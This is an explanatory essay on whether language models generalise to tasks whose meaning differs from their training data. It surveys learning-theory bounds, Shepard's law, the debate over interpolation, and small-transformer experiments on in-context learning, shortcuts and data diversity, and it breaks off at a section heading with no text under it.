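# Generalisation to new meanings: how language models handle tasks unlike their training data

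## The claim, and what "similar to the training data" means

Language models are computer programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of existing text. A common claim is that they do well on new material only when it resembles their training data, and that they fail at tasks whose meaning is new without further training. If this is true, a model's performance on familiar tasks is a poor guide to its performance on new kinds of task, and each new kind requires new training data.

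Arithmetic gives a small example. A model whose training text contained millions of sums will probably get 48,317 + 90,226 right, even if that exact sum appeared nowhere in the text. Now tell the model that for the next ten questions the plus sign means "take the larger of the two numbers", and ask for 3 + 5. The characters could hardly be more familiar, but the right answer is now 5, and nearly every sum in the training text suggests 8. On the claim, the model should manage the long addition and fail the short one. (Current models cope with a swap this small. The disputed cases have the same structure and a good deal more of it.)

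### Where a model's abilities come from

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Jagged Intelligence*, a 2026 essay in The Yale Review by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, describes the procedure. The model receives a stretch of text with the last word missing and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A separate program then adjusts the model's weights, the strengths of the connections between its simulated neurons, so that the actual next word becomes more probable. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, had about 175 billion weights.

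The training distribution is the range of examples a model was trained on and how often each kind occurs. Frequency matters as much as range, because a kind of problem that appears only three times in the training text may have almost no effect on the weights. Test material is out-of-distribution when its kind was absent from the training data or very rare in it.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on data chosen for a task or behaviour, such as writing code or holding a conversation. An extreme form, test-time training, briefly fine-tunes the model on the examples in a single test problem just before the model answers it. In-context learning leaves the weights unchanged, and the model picks up a task from instructions or examples in the prompt. Researchers call a test zero-shot when the prompt contains no worked examples and few-shot when it contains a few, so the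 plus-sign exercise is a zero-shot test.

Many current systems also work as agents, which are models that act in steps, using tools such as a code interpreter and receiving the results before the next step. The software that gives an agent tools, memory and instructions during a test is called its harness. Tool results normally reach the model as text in its prompt, so an agent that works out an unfamiliar rule by trial and error, with its weights fixed, is still learning in context.

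The claim's exception for further training plainly covers fine-tuning and test-time training, but it can't also cover in-context learning, or there would be nothing left to test. A model that learns a truly new rule from its prompt is therefore a counterexample.

### A new look and a new meaning

The sum with large numbers and the sum with the altered plus sign are new in different ways, and learning theory provides a way to distinguish them. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) defines a domain as a distribution of inputs together with a rule that assigns each input its correct label. Either can change while the other stays the same.

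Their example is a spam filter. Engineers train it on existing users' mail and then want it to work for a new user. The new user's mail has different senders and topics, but the filter has a fair chance of working as long as people broadly agree on what spam is. Statisticians call this covariate shift, meaning that the inputs change but the labelling rule doesn't. If the new user instead regards every newsletter as spam, including the ones everybody else reads, the same message may arrive in that user's inbox and an existing user's with opposite correct labels. The message looks the same, but its meaning has changed in the only sense that matters to the filter, which is whether it counts as spam.

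Semantic distance is how far the meaning of a test task is from the meanings in the training data, by some stated measure. Semantic novelty means that a task needs a concept, rule or symbol meaning that the training data did not contain. Real tasks often combine a new appearance with a new meaning, because a new concept tends to bring new words. To attribute a failure to the new meaning, an experimenter has to keep the appearance fixed.

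### Two readings of an "inverse relation"

People sometimes describe the claim as an "inverse relation" between semantic similarity and extrapolation, where extrapolation means going beyond the training data. Taken literally, this is backwards. It would mean that models extrapolate worse as similarity increases and do best on the tasks least like their training, which hardly anyone who uses the phrase believes.

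Two related claims are defensible. On the distance reading, accuracy is inversely related to semantic distance from the training data, so similarity helps. On the interference reading, a system that generalises by similarity makes characteristic mistakes wherever similar things call for different treatment, so similarity can hurt, but only in those cases.

Interference could plausibly explain a result described in Mitchell's essay, from tests by researchers at Apple. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, since the size of the five doesn't matter. Several models did dramatically worse when the researchers added irrelevant remarks like this. Nearly every number in a school word problem is needed for the answer, so a problem with an irrelevant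 number closely resembles problems in which that number counts. That explanation fits the errors, but the drop in scores doesn't prove it.

*Bound by semanticity* (Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues, 2025) gives the interference reading a mathematical form. Suppose a system holds two items in memory and then receives a third, the probe. In the similarity task, which stands in for generalising, the system has to pick the item nearer to the probe. In the identification task, the probe is a copy of one of the items, and the system has to pick the item it matches. The system treats two things as similar if they lie within some fixed distance of each other, and as unrelated otherwise. Let b be the share of the space that lies within this distance of a typical point.

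Both success rates follow from counting cases. In the identification task the matching item is always within range. The other item is within range too with probability b, and then the system can only guess, and guesses wrong half the time:

p(identify) = 1 − b/2

In the similarity task the system is certain to be right when exactly one item is in range, which happens with probability 2b(1 − b). Otherwise it guesses:

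p(generalise) = 1/2 + b − b²

(A further term lowers the second figure in spaces where some regions are more crowded than others.) With b near zero, identification is perfect and generalisation is at chance. At b = 0.1, identification is correct 95% of the time and generalisation 59%. At b = 0.5 both are 75%, the maximum for generalisation. Above that, both decline because too many things look alike. Identification also gets worse with more items in memory, dropping to about 20% with ten items at b = 0.5.

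The experiments support parts of this picture. Nurisso and colleagues observed the trade-off directly when they fine-tuned an image-recognition network on bird photographs. The more weight they gave to judging which species were close evolutionary relatives, the worse the network became at naming the species. They also asked three small open language models which of two people was born closer to a given year, and accuracy fell as the year moved away from the two birth dates. This is evidence for a limited range of similarity, but it doesn't test whether a wider range has a downside.

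The most important limitation here, which Nurisso and colleagues state themselves, is that their model assumes representations that are not built from reusable parts. This excludes syntax, analogy and arithmetic, and so also excludes a new rule for the plus sign. The theorem therefore explains why similarity-based systems confuse similar items, but it sets no limit on a system that can take a rule and apply it.

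### Shepard's law

The best-known formal version of the distance reading comes from psychology. In 1987 Roger Shepard proposed that the tendency to extend what one has learned about one thing to another decays exponentially with the distance between them in the learner's mental space:

g = exp(−kd)

Here g is the strength of generalisation, which is 1 for the original item, d is the distance from that item, and k sets how steeply g falls with distance. With k = 1, g is 0.37 at distance 1 and 0.14 at distance 2. Each further unit of distance multiplies g by 0.37 again, so generalisation weakens quickly but never reaches zero.

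Shepard derived the curve from an example that he and Kannappan restate in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*. An animal eats an unfamiliar plant and learns that it is poisonous. The plant's natural kind fills a region of the space of possible plants, but the animal doesn't know the region's size or where its edges are. The chance that another plant belongs to the same kind is the chance that a region covering the first plant also covers the second. Averaging over the candidate regions gives a roughly exponential curve for almost any reasonable assumption about their sizes, and an exactly exponential one under the assumption that builds in the least prior information. Shepard and Kannappan also built a small neural network with 20 inputs in a row, trained it to respond to the tenth, and got the predicted decay on either side.

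Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023), in *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, tested the law on 605,019 human judgments about photographs of animals, fruits and vegetables. Some participants rated how similar two pictures were. Others learned that the animal in one picture had a fictitious enzyme and rated how likely the animal in the other was to have it too. An exponential curve fitted the results with an average correlation of 0.96 after correction for noise in the ratings. Sims (2018), in *Efficient coding explains the universal law of generalization in human perception*, derived the law from limits on information processing and concluded that it should hold for artificial systems as well as biological ones. Rakshit, Goldberg and Conklin (2026), in *Similarity All The Way Up*, apply the same idea to similarities between whole languages.

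The exact shape of the curve is less settled than the word "universal" suggests. Nosofsky (1988) reported data that followed a Gaussian curve, in which similarity depends on the square of the distance. With the same scale, this curve gives a similarity of 0.37 at distance 1, as before, but only 0.02 at distance 2. *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026), a study of how language models choose between items, treats the question as open and runs its whole analysis under both curves.

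Two features of the law limit how well it supports the claim about AI. The first is how researchers measure distance. Marjieh and colleagues, like Shepard, used multidimensional scaling, a procedure that takes people's similarity ratings and places items on a map so that similar ones sit close together. Similarity therefore has to fall with distance on the map, and the discovery is the shape of that fall. Likewise, if researchers measure how far a task is from a model's training by how badly the model does on it, performance falls with distance by definition.

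The other is that g measures readiness to generalise, not accuracy. An animal that doesn't extend "poisonous" to a distant plant may well be right. We can infer falling accuracy from Shepard's law only if the learner has nothing better to go on than its response to nearby cases. That's plausible for a pigeon pecking at coloured lights. The dispute is over whether it's true of a large language model with a new rule in its prompt.

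### A ceiling on error

Learning theory has a result that speaks about accuracy directly. Ben-David and colleagues consider a classifier, a program that gives yes-or-no answers, trained in a source domain and tested in a target domain. Leaving aside a term for the error that comes from working with finite samples, they prove:

target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ

Source error is how often the classifier is wrong on the kind of data it was trained on. The divergence measures how much source and target inputs differ, relative to the class of classifiers under consideration. Two classifiers in the class may disagree more often on one set of inputs than on the other, and the divergence is twice the largest such gap for any pair, so it runs from 0 to 2. The last term, λ, is the combined error of the best joint hypothesis, which is the smallest sum of source error and target error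 that any single classifier in the class can reach. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021), a later paper that builds on the result, describes the divergence as capturing a mismatch in the inputs and λ as capturing a mismatch in the labelling.

For example, a spam filter might misclassify 5% of its old users' mail. Suppose the divergence between their mail and a new user's is 0.2, and some single filter has error rates on the two sets of mail that add up to 0.02. The original filter's error rate on the new user's mail is then at most 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.17, where 0.10 is half the divergence, and it may be much lower.

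Two more extreme cases show that the ceiling does not determine the actual error. In the first, a classifier learns to sort numbers into even and odd from numbers below a thousand, and is tested on numbers above a million. Among the classifiers that fit the training data perfectly, one labels every number correctly and another swaps the labels above a thousand. These two agree on every training number and disagree on every test number, so the divergence is at its maximum of 2 and the ceiling on target error is 100%. Yet a classifier that has learned the correct rule makes no mistakes on the test numbers.

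In the plus sign example, suppose a classifier labels statements such as "3 + 5 = 8" and "3 + 5 = 5" as correct or incorrect, where the stated answer is always either the total or the larger number. It is trained with the sign meaning addition, then tested, without warning, with the sign meaning "the larger of the two numbers". The training and test inputs are identical, so the divergence between them is zero. But every correct label has flipped, so any classifier's training and test error rates add up to 1, and a classifier that was perfect in training gets every test statement wrong.

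| Case | Source error | ½ × divergence | λ | Ceiling on target error | Actual target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter, new user | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.17 | At most 0.17 |
| Even or odd, much larger numbers | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 or 1, depending on the rule learned |
| Plus sign changes meaning without warning | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A learner can therefore fail completely or succeed perfectly when the distance is large. The outcome depends on which of the many rules that fit the training data it has learned, and the bound contains no information about that. The theorem only limits how large the error can be, so people are wrong to cite it as proof that models must fail far from their training data.

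In the plus-sign case, failure is guaranteed only if nothing warns the model that the meaning has changed, so the case supports the sceptic less than it seems to. If the prompt states which meaning is in force, that statement becomes part of the input, and a single function can use it to be right under both meanings. λ can then drop to zero. The input is still unfamiliar, since it is a sum with an odd instruction in front of it, but the outcome now depends on the rule the model learned. So a new meaning, which is an insuperable barrier for a spam filter, need not be one for a system that can take instructions.

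(The theorem concerns yes-or-no classifiers from a class of limited complexity. For language models it is a way of sorting cases, and nobody can use it to calculate an error rate for a frontier system.)

### The dispute over extrapolation

Arguments about the claim often depend on whether neural networks "merely interpolate", meaning that they fill in the gaps between training examples. The usual geometric definition uses the convex hull, the shape a rubber sheet would take if stretched tightly around all the training points. A model interpolates when a test point is inside the hull and extrapolates when it is outside.

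Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that on this definition practically everything is extrapolation. A space with many dimensions has so many directions that a new point nearly always lies outside the hull in one of them. For points scattered evenly in a ball, the number of training examples needed to enclose a new one grows as 2^(d/2)/d, where d is the number of dimensions. At 100 dimensions that is about 11 trillion examples, and a small colour photograph has thousands of dimensions. The same thing happens inside a trained network. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, 90% of test images fell inside the hull measured using 10 of the network's 512 internal features, but only 1% did with 30 features. (*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already pointed out that high-dimensional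 data require extrapolation even when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data.) Since these networks work very well, Balestriero and colleagues conclude that lying outside the hull is a poor indicator of performance, and they call for better definitions.

In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) accepts the geometric argument but disputes the coordinates it uses. For example, if a test point lies halfway along a circular arc between two training points, it is between them along the arc but off the straight line that joins them. Bonnasse-Gahot used a second network to recover coordinates that follow curves like this from the internal activity of image classifiers. Four to eight dimensions were enough to preserve the classifiers' accuracy, and nearly all the test images fell inside the hull in that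 space.

So whether a network interpolates depends on the space in which one draws the hull. Bonnasse-Gahot also tested which measure predicted errors, using a 16-dimensional version in which about half the test images fell inside the hull. Distance to the nearest training example predicted errors well, while hull membership added little, and not reliably. The network was usually right on points close to a training example, even outside the hull, and at risk of error on points far from any example, even inside it. François Chollet, the designer of the ARC puzzles, calls this local generalisation.

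This supports the distance reading, though the evidence comes from small networks that sorted handwritten digits and tiny photographs into ten classes. The distances that predicted errors were measured in the network's own internal space, and the better networks placed new images closer to old ones. Training had therefore produced the measure of distance as well as the ability to classify images. A model may represent two tasks as similar when a person sees nothing in common between them, or represent them as very different when a person considers them alike.

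### Measuring distance when the training data are secret

All of these measures need the training data, or at least a fair sample of it. Ben-David and colleagues estimate divergence by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If it does no better than chance, the domains look alike. Finding the best possible classifier is generally intractable, so they use an approximation, which is workable for anyone who has examples from both domains.

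Outsiders who study the strongest language models can see the tasks but not the training data, because the leading developers do not publish it. Mitchell points out in The Yale Review that OpenAI has not even revealed the size of its later models. Fine-tuning adds more undisclosed data, much of it written or rated by paid workers. When a model solves a strange-looking problem, an outsider usually can't rule out that something very similar was in the training data.

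The simplest form of this worry is contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data. Mitchell gives the example of GPT-4, which did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. Comparing dates in this way, or searching the training text, can expose this kind of contamination. A close paraphrase, or a problem with the same structure in another setting, is much harder to find, and researchers have not agreed on how different a problem must be to count as new.

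Researchers work around the secrecy in several ways, each with a drawback. They can train small models on data they control, but the results may not carry over to large ones. They can count how often a topic appears in public text, but this is only a rough guide to the hidden corpus. Or they can invent rules and symbols that did not exist when training ended, which ensures that the surface form is new, though the underlying idea may not be.

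### Sceptics and their opponents

Mitchell is among the most careful defenders of the sceptical view. She says today's systems "struggle with tasks that differ sufficiently from their training data", and that their abilities are jagged, so they can do very well on one problem and surprisingly badly on another that looks much the same to a person. She acknowledges their successes, including gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. She attributes the failures to models learning by passively predicting text, whereas people learn by intervening in a world they care about, and she concludes that any internal models of the world these systems have are unlike ours. She was still arguing that human and machine reasoning differ in August 2026, in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*

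Some people who build the systems agree with part of this. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in the autumn of 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and called the problem fundamental. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind defends a narrower thesis in a position paper called *LLMs can't jump*, which the Chinese technology outlet ifanr (爱范儿) describes in *AI提不出下一个“王的猜想”* (2026). Zahavy accepts that models find patterns in data and are getting good at deducing consequences from axioms. But he thinks they lack the ability to propose a new concept or replace an axiom, as Einstein did when he imagined a man in an accelerating lift and saw that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. A model could therefore prove any number of hard theorems without refuting his thesis.

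On the other side, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature*, that current systems already have general intelligence by reasonable standards. The group includes philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist. They object to sceptical hypotheses that "retreat before each new success", and call this habit dogma rather than scientific theory.

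The charge of being untestable doesn't apply to Zahavy's thesis, because Zahavy names in advance an achievement that would refute it. But it is a serious problem for the looser claim that usually opens this debate. Defenders of that claim can explain any failure by saying the task was too unlike the training data, and any success by saying the data must have contained something similar. As long as nobody can inspect the data, they can always reply this way, so the claim can't be tested. Chen and colleagues are right to reject this reply. The remedy is to state before the test how distance from the training data will be measured, and how low a score, at what distance, would count as failure.

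## Small models trained on controlled data: when they learn the general rule

Researchers who generate their own training data can measure exactly how far any test case lies from it. These experiments use toy tasks, with data such as simple curves, weighted sums and strings of arbitrary symbols.

### What plain networks do outside their range

In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that the predictions of the simplest networks turned into straight lines almost as soon as they left the training data. They studied feedforward networks, which pass numbers through a series of layers, built from a common unit called a ReLU. A ReLU outputs its input when the input is positive and zero when it is negative. Its graph therefore has two straight pieces, and the graph of a whole network consists of many such pieces joined together. Training arranges these pieces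 to follow a curve closely within the training range, but there are no data beyond that range to make them bend. For very wide two-layer networks, Xu and colleagues proved that the predictions become straight lines in every direction away from the origin.

Suppose that a network learns y = x² from values of x between −1 and 1 and fits the curve perfectly there. At x = 1 the curve has height 1 and slope 2. If the network carries on along the tangent, its prediction at x = 3 is 1 + 2 × (3 − 1) = 5, while the truth is 9. At x = 10 it predicts 19, and the truth is 100. (A real network's line may have a somewhat different slope, but no straight line can keep up with the curve.)

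How badly a network does far from its training data depends on whether the way it extrapolates matches the true rule. The error here grows from 4 to 81 as x moves away, which seems to support the distance reading, but the same networks extrapolate correctly to any distance when the true rule is linear and the training data cover every direction. In theory, a linear rule with d inputs needs only 2d well-chosen examples, two on opposite sides of zero for each input. When Xu and colleagues held one input constant during training, or allowed some inputs to take only negative values, the errors outside the training range became much larger. The type of unit also affects which rules a network can extrapolate. Two-layer networks of quadratic units extrapolated quadratic curves well, although four-layer ones did not.

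Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that the predictions of networks with many inputs, such as image classifiers, instead tend to drift towards a constant as the inputs become less like the training data. The constant is usually close to the best prediction possible without seeing the input. For a classifier trained on equal numbers of the ten digits, that means a probability of 10% for each digit. The pattern appeared across eight datasets of images and text, three training objectives and several network designs, but it did not hold for adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to fool the network.

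Kang and colleagues' explanation is that an unfamiliar input matches the network's weights poorly, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on the biases, fixed numbers that each layer adds whatever the input. They also used this tendency to make networks abstain on unfamiliar inputs. They trained networks to predict a reward of +1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, a blind guess has an average reward of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so a network that falls back on average rewards abstains.

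The two findings probably differ because they involve different kinds of distance from the training data. Xu and colleagues fed their networks larger and larger numbers, whereas a rotated or noisy photograph contains ordinary pixel values in an unfamiliar arrangement. Neither kind of network can take instructions. Each applies the one rule in its weights to every input, so a fair test of the claim about language models needs a network that works out its task from the prompt.

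### Learning the task from the prompt

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, ran such a test with small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Each task is a list of ten coefficients. An input is ten numbers, and the correct answer is the sum of those numbers, each multiplied by its coefficient. With only two coefficients, 0.6 and 0.8, the inputs 1 and 2 would give 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. The prompt contains about fifty inputs, with answers for all but the last, and the model has to predict the missing answer. It never receives the coefficients, so it has to learn the task in context.

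The squares of the coefficients in each list add up to 1, so every task is a point on the surface of a sphere in ten dimensions. Goddard and colleagues chose one point as the pole and trained each model only on tasks within some angle φ of it, which form a cap. The cap covers half the sphere at φ = 90° and all of it at 180°. They trained twelve models, with φ from 15° to 180° in steps of 15°, and tested each one on tasks from bands 5° wide at increasing angles from the pole.

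They distinguished three possible outcomes:

- A model might fail outside its cap, at best answering as if the task were the nearest one inside.
- It might do better than that, but reach full accuracy only when its training covered the whole sphere.
- There might be a critical angle, well short of 180°, beyond which a model handles every task on the sphere as well as if it had trained on all of them.

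Goddard and colleagues observed the last of these. With caps smaller than about 120°, the models did well inside the cap and worse outside it. With larger caps, the error was low and nearly the same in every band, all the way to the opposite pole. When they added random noise with a variance of 0.25 to the answers, the critical angle rose to about 135°. It stayed near 120° when they changed the number of layers or coefficients, even with only three coefficients.

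Suppose an ideal statistician assumes that every task comes from the training cap. Given a task outside the cap, the statistician can do no better than choose the nearest task inside. With a cap of 120° and a test task at 175°, the nearest training task is 55° away, and the average squared error is 2 − 2 cos 55°, or about 0.85. The worst possible error is 4, for a guess with every sign reversed. The transformers did far better than the statistician. Even models trained on a 45° cap, which covers less than 1% of a ten-dimensional sphere, beat the ideal statistician for that cap on tasks near the opposite pole.

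A 120° cap covers 75% of an ordinary sphere and about 94% of a ten-dimensional one, because most of the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies near the equator. But the tasks outside the cap are very unlike the training tasks, and near the opposite pole the coefficients are almost the exact negatives of those at the centre of the cap. The critical angle also stayed the same while the share of the sphere inside it changed, so the share of tasks seen in training can't fully explain the generalisation.

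### Why there is a threshold

A model can fit the training data in at least two ways. It can search for the best match among the tasks in its cap, or it can solve for the coefficients, whatever they are. Ten noiseless examples determine ten unknown coefficients exactly. Least squares, the standard method for finding them, works equally well anywhere on the sphere.

The specialised procedure has an advantage in training because it starts from a good guess and needs fewer examples. Inside their caps, Goddard and colleagues' specialised models beat least squares when the prompt contained only a few examples. A guess based on a wider cap is less useful, which is presumably why the specialised procedure eventually loses its advantage. Past the critical angle, the models performed much like least squares. *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks in-Context* (2025) describes the same trade-off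 in a mathematical model, where adapting closely to the structure of the training tasks improves results on similar tasks but reduces robustness elsewhere.

The number of training tasks matters as well as their spread. Goddard and colleagues trained 480 further models on between 4 and 2,048 distinct tasks. Models trained on few tasks memorised them and failed on new ones, even inside the cap. Models trained on many tasks from a narrow cap solved new tasks only inside that cap. Models trained on many widely spread tasks solved new tasks across the whole sphere.

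The amount of training can also determine which procedure a model uses. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) gives a theory for artificial documents, each belonging to one of a fixed set of topics. A topic is a list of how often each symbol occurs. The general procedure estimates those frequencies from the document so far. If a symbol has occurred c times among t symbols, and the vocabulary has K symbols, its estimated probability is (c + 1)/(t + K). With 3 occurrences among 10 symbols and a vocabulary of 32, that is 4/42, or about 10%. This works for any topic. The specialised procedure identifies which known topic the document belongs to, which is more accurate for known topics but useless for new ones.

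The theory predicts that the general procedure appears early, and the specialised one only after the number of symbols seen in training exceeds the number of parameters that describe the topics. Small transformers followed this prediction closely. One experiment had 512 topics and 32 distinct symbols, so roughly 16,000 parameters described the topics. More training on the same limited material can therefore push a model away from the general solution instead of widening the range it can handle.

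### Combinations of old ingredients, and new ingredients

Even a narrow cap in Goddard and colleagues' study contains tasks that tilt slightly in each of the ten dimensions, so every model had some practice with every coefficient. Other studies have removed dimensions altogether. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (2025) considers a simplified transformer whose training tasks come from several subspaces, for instance one set of tasks that uses only the first three inputs and another that uses only the next three. It proves that the model can then handle tasks that mix the two sets, even if no such mixture occurred in training.

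The model can't handle tasks outside the span of the training subspaces, meaning tasks that no mixture of the training tasks can produce. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) tests this in a similar setting and finds that generalisation stops at the edge of that span. If the tenth coefficient is zero in every training task, training gives the model no reason to use the tenth input, so it can't do tasks that depend on that input. In these experiments, a task has to lie within the span for the model to generalise to it, but this isn't sufficient, because models trained on narrow caps specialised even though their training tasks spanned the whole space.

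A new weighting of familiar inputs is a new task in a fairly weak sense, and a transformer with varied enough training can handle it. A dependence that never occurred in training is closer to a new concept, and the sceptic's prediction holds there. Goddard and colleagues also list failures that other groups observed when the test tasks were at right angles to the training tasks, or when the relation between the examples and the answer changed. Their own threshold also varies with the type of problem. It was about 135° for yes-or-no answers, and either 60° or 135° for a nonlinear rule, depending on how they sampled the rule's parameters.

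### When a shortcut is simpler than the rule

As in the odd-and-even example, the data can't settle which rule a model learns, so its preferences have to. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, analyse one such preference, for simplicity. They imagine a learner that always picks the rule with the shortest description, in bits, among those that fit the training data. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error on new data from the same distribution is at most:

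(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

L is the length of the chosen rule and n is the number of training examples. A 1,000-bit rule that fits 100,000 examples has an error of at most 0.7%, with 99% confidence. The guarantee holds for any short rule that fits the examples, even if it isn't the one the researchers intended.

Yang and colleagues call a rule a shortcut if it fits all the training data and is shorter than the intended rule. For example, a model might be trained to recognise strings that consist of some 0s followed by the same number of 1s. If the training strings have at most four symbols, only 01 and 0011 qualify. A rule that lists those two strings may well be shorter than one that counts, and it makes no mistakes in training, but it wrongly rejects 000111.

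The experiments use nested arithmetic problems that keep only the last digit of each result. To solve add(square(double(2)), 1), a model doubles 2 to get 4, squares it to get 16, keeps the 6, and adds 1 to get 7. One small transformer wrote all its steps in a single record and reread the whole record before each new step, as chain-of-thought reasoning normally works. A recursive model with the same network design opened a separate context for each sub-problem and passed back only the answer.

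Both were nearly perfect on expressions like those in training. Yang and colleagues then tested them on expressions whose full record was longer than the training limit of 595 tokens (the units of text a model reads).

| Length of full record, as a multiple of the training limit | Model that reads the whole record | Model that reads one sub-problem at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
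| 1 to 1.25 | 79.0% | 99.3% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 24.5% | 99.3% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 14.2% | 99.6% |
| 3 to 5 | 10.1% | 92.4% |
| Over 5 | 9.7% | 76.4% |

A random digit is right about 10% of the time, so the model that reads everything is soon reduced to guessing. Its column is about as clean an illustration of the distance reading as one could hope for. The other column complicates matters, because the problems are the same. For the recursive model, a very long problem consists of short, familiar ones, and its accuracy dropped most in the longest cases, where some of the sub-problems were themselves longer than any in training. Distance has to take account of what a model reads at each step as well as the task as a whole. (The recursive model had help, since the researchers supplied the scheme for dividing up the problems, and its guarantee doesn't extend to kinds of sub-problem it has never met.)

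Yang and colleagues also planted shortcuts. In one experiment, a number deep in the working always equalled the final answer during training but no longer did so in testing. The accuracy of the model that read the whole record fell from 100% to 7.0%, and it gave the planted number in 92.7% of test cases. The recursive model, which had no access to that number at the final step, still got 87.3% right. Across six such experiments, the model that read the whole record followed the shortcut in 69.7% to 99.3% of its answers.

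These are the mistakes that the interference explanation predicts. The model applied a pattern that had always worked in training to problems where it no longer did. Accuracy collapsed even though the test problems had the same format as the training problems, and a simple measure of distance would have rated the two sets as similar.

### How varied data make the rule win

One way to block a shortcut is to hide the information it needs, as the recursive model does. Another is to make the shortcut expensive. In a study of when networks learn abstract rules, Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, gave small models one complete pattern and one unfinished pattern. After "cat red cat, dog blue", the answer is "dog", because the first pattern has the form ABA. After "cat red red, dog blue", the answer is "blue", because the form is ABB.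 (The real experiments used arbitrary symbols in place of words.)

In the hardest version, every symbol in the training data appeared only in role A or only in role B, as if A were always an animal and B always a colour. A model can then answer every training example with a shortcut: if the third word is an animal, copy the first word of the unfinished pattern, and if it is a colour, copy the second. Li and Webb swapped the roles in the test, so after "red cat red, blue dog", the rule gives "blue" and the shortcut gives "dog".

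With a vocabulary of 100 symbols, models trained on fully biased data failed the swapped test. With much larger vocabularies they passed it, even though nothing in their training distinguished the rule from the shortcut. A possible explanation is that the rule has a shorter description length when the vocabulary is large. The shortcut requires storing the role of every symbol, which takes about 100 bits for 100 symbols and 10,000 bits for 10,000, while the length of the rule doesn't depend on the number of symbols.

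Li and Webb also examined the models' internal activity, this time using unbiased data. They replaced the activity typical of an ABA example with that typical of an ABB example, kept the symbols the same, and counted how often the answer switched to the one the other rule would give. A high rate of switching shows that the model represents the rule separately from the symbols and uses it to produce the answer. When models had just become accurate, the rate was zero with 50 symbols, 5% with 100, and close to 100% with 500 or more. With 100 symbols, increasing the number of rules from two to ten raised the rate from 5% to 95%. A plain network without attention, the mechanism by which a transformer relates one word to another, reached 100% with a vocabulary of 10,000. This is strong evidence that, at least on this task, the variety of the data matters more than the design of the network.

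The swapped test is a serious counterexample to the claim about similarity. Two models were trained on data in which every symbol had one fixed role, then tested on the same kind of reversal, and only the one with the larger vocabulary succeeded. The test departs equally far from the roles both models learned, so that distance can't explain the difference in their results.

*Facts in Stats* (Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis, 2025) measured the effects of variety in training data, using 100 invented facts and ten templates of filler text. When each fact appeared in only one or two templates, models could fail to recall it in the others, and for some types of template no amount of extra training fixed this. Spreading each fact over more templates fixed the problem, but the models then took longer to learn the facts at all, so an intermediate level of variety worked best when training was short.

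### New behaviour in familiar forms

In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026) measure semantic distance on a continuous scale, which none of these other studies does. They generated about seven million short arithmetic programs, each a formula in x built from up to six operations such as multiplication, sine and square root. A small transformer received 1,000 inputs with their outputs and had to write a program that reproduced the outputs. Any program with matching outputs counted as correct.

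Voigt and colleagues placed every program on two maps. On the semantic map, programs lie close together if their output curves between x = −10 and x = 10 have similar shapes, after adjusting for scale. On the syntactic map, programs lie close together if they have similar structures. The researchers drew a boundary around the central 80% of programs on each map. They trained a model on programs from inside the boundary and tested it on new programs from both sides.

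On the semantic map, the model solved 13.1% of the problems at the first attempt, both inside and outside the boundary. With ten attempts, it solved 35.9% inside and 36.6% outside. On the syntactic map, first-attempt accuracy fell from 18.8% inside the boundary to 13.0% outside it, a relative drop of about 30%, and larger models did not close the gap.

The distance reading predicts that accuracy falls as meanings move away from the training data. Here accuracy did not fall, even though the programs outside the boundary were further from their nearest neighbours in the training set. The distance reading is therefore false as a general law, but the result is consistent with a narrower version, in which accuracy falls when the answer needs an unfamiliar structure.

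The model failed on most problems on both sides of the boundary, so this result shows equal performance more than good performance. "Meaning" here is the shape of a curve, and every new curve still came from the same nine operations. In the terms of the subspace studies, these were new combinations of old ingredients. Voigt and colleagues also didn't let the model reason in steps before answering.

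Their other experiments also give the distance reading some support. A model trained on programs spread evenly across the semantic map solved 30.5% of new problems chosen in the same way, but only about 10% of problems chosen in other ways. In tests like these, the problems that models solved tended to be closer to the training data than the ones they failed. Voigt and colleagues conclude that the models work by a kind of fuzzy retrieval from nearby examples. That fits these results but does not easily explain the unchanged 13.1%. A model trained on a more varied mixture solved about 19% of the problems in each of the three kinds of test, which agrees with the other studies' findings on diversity.

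### From small models to large ones

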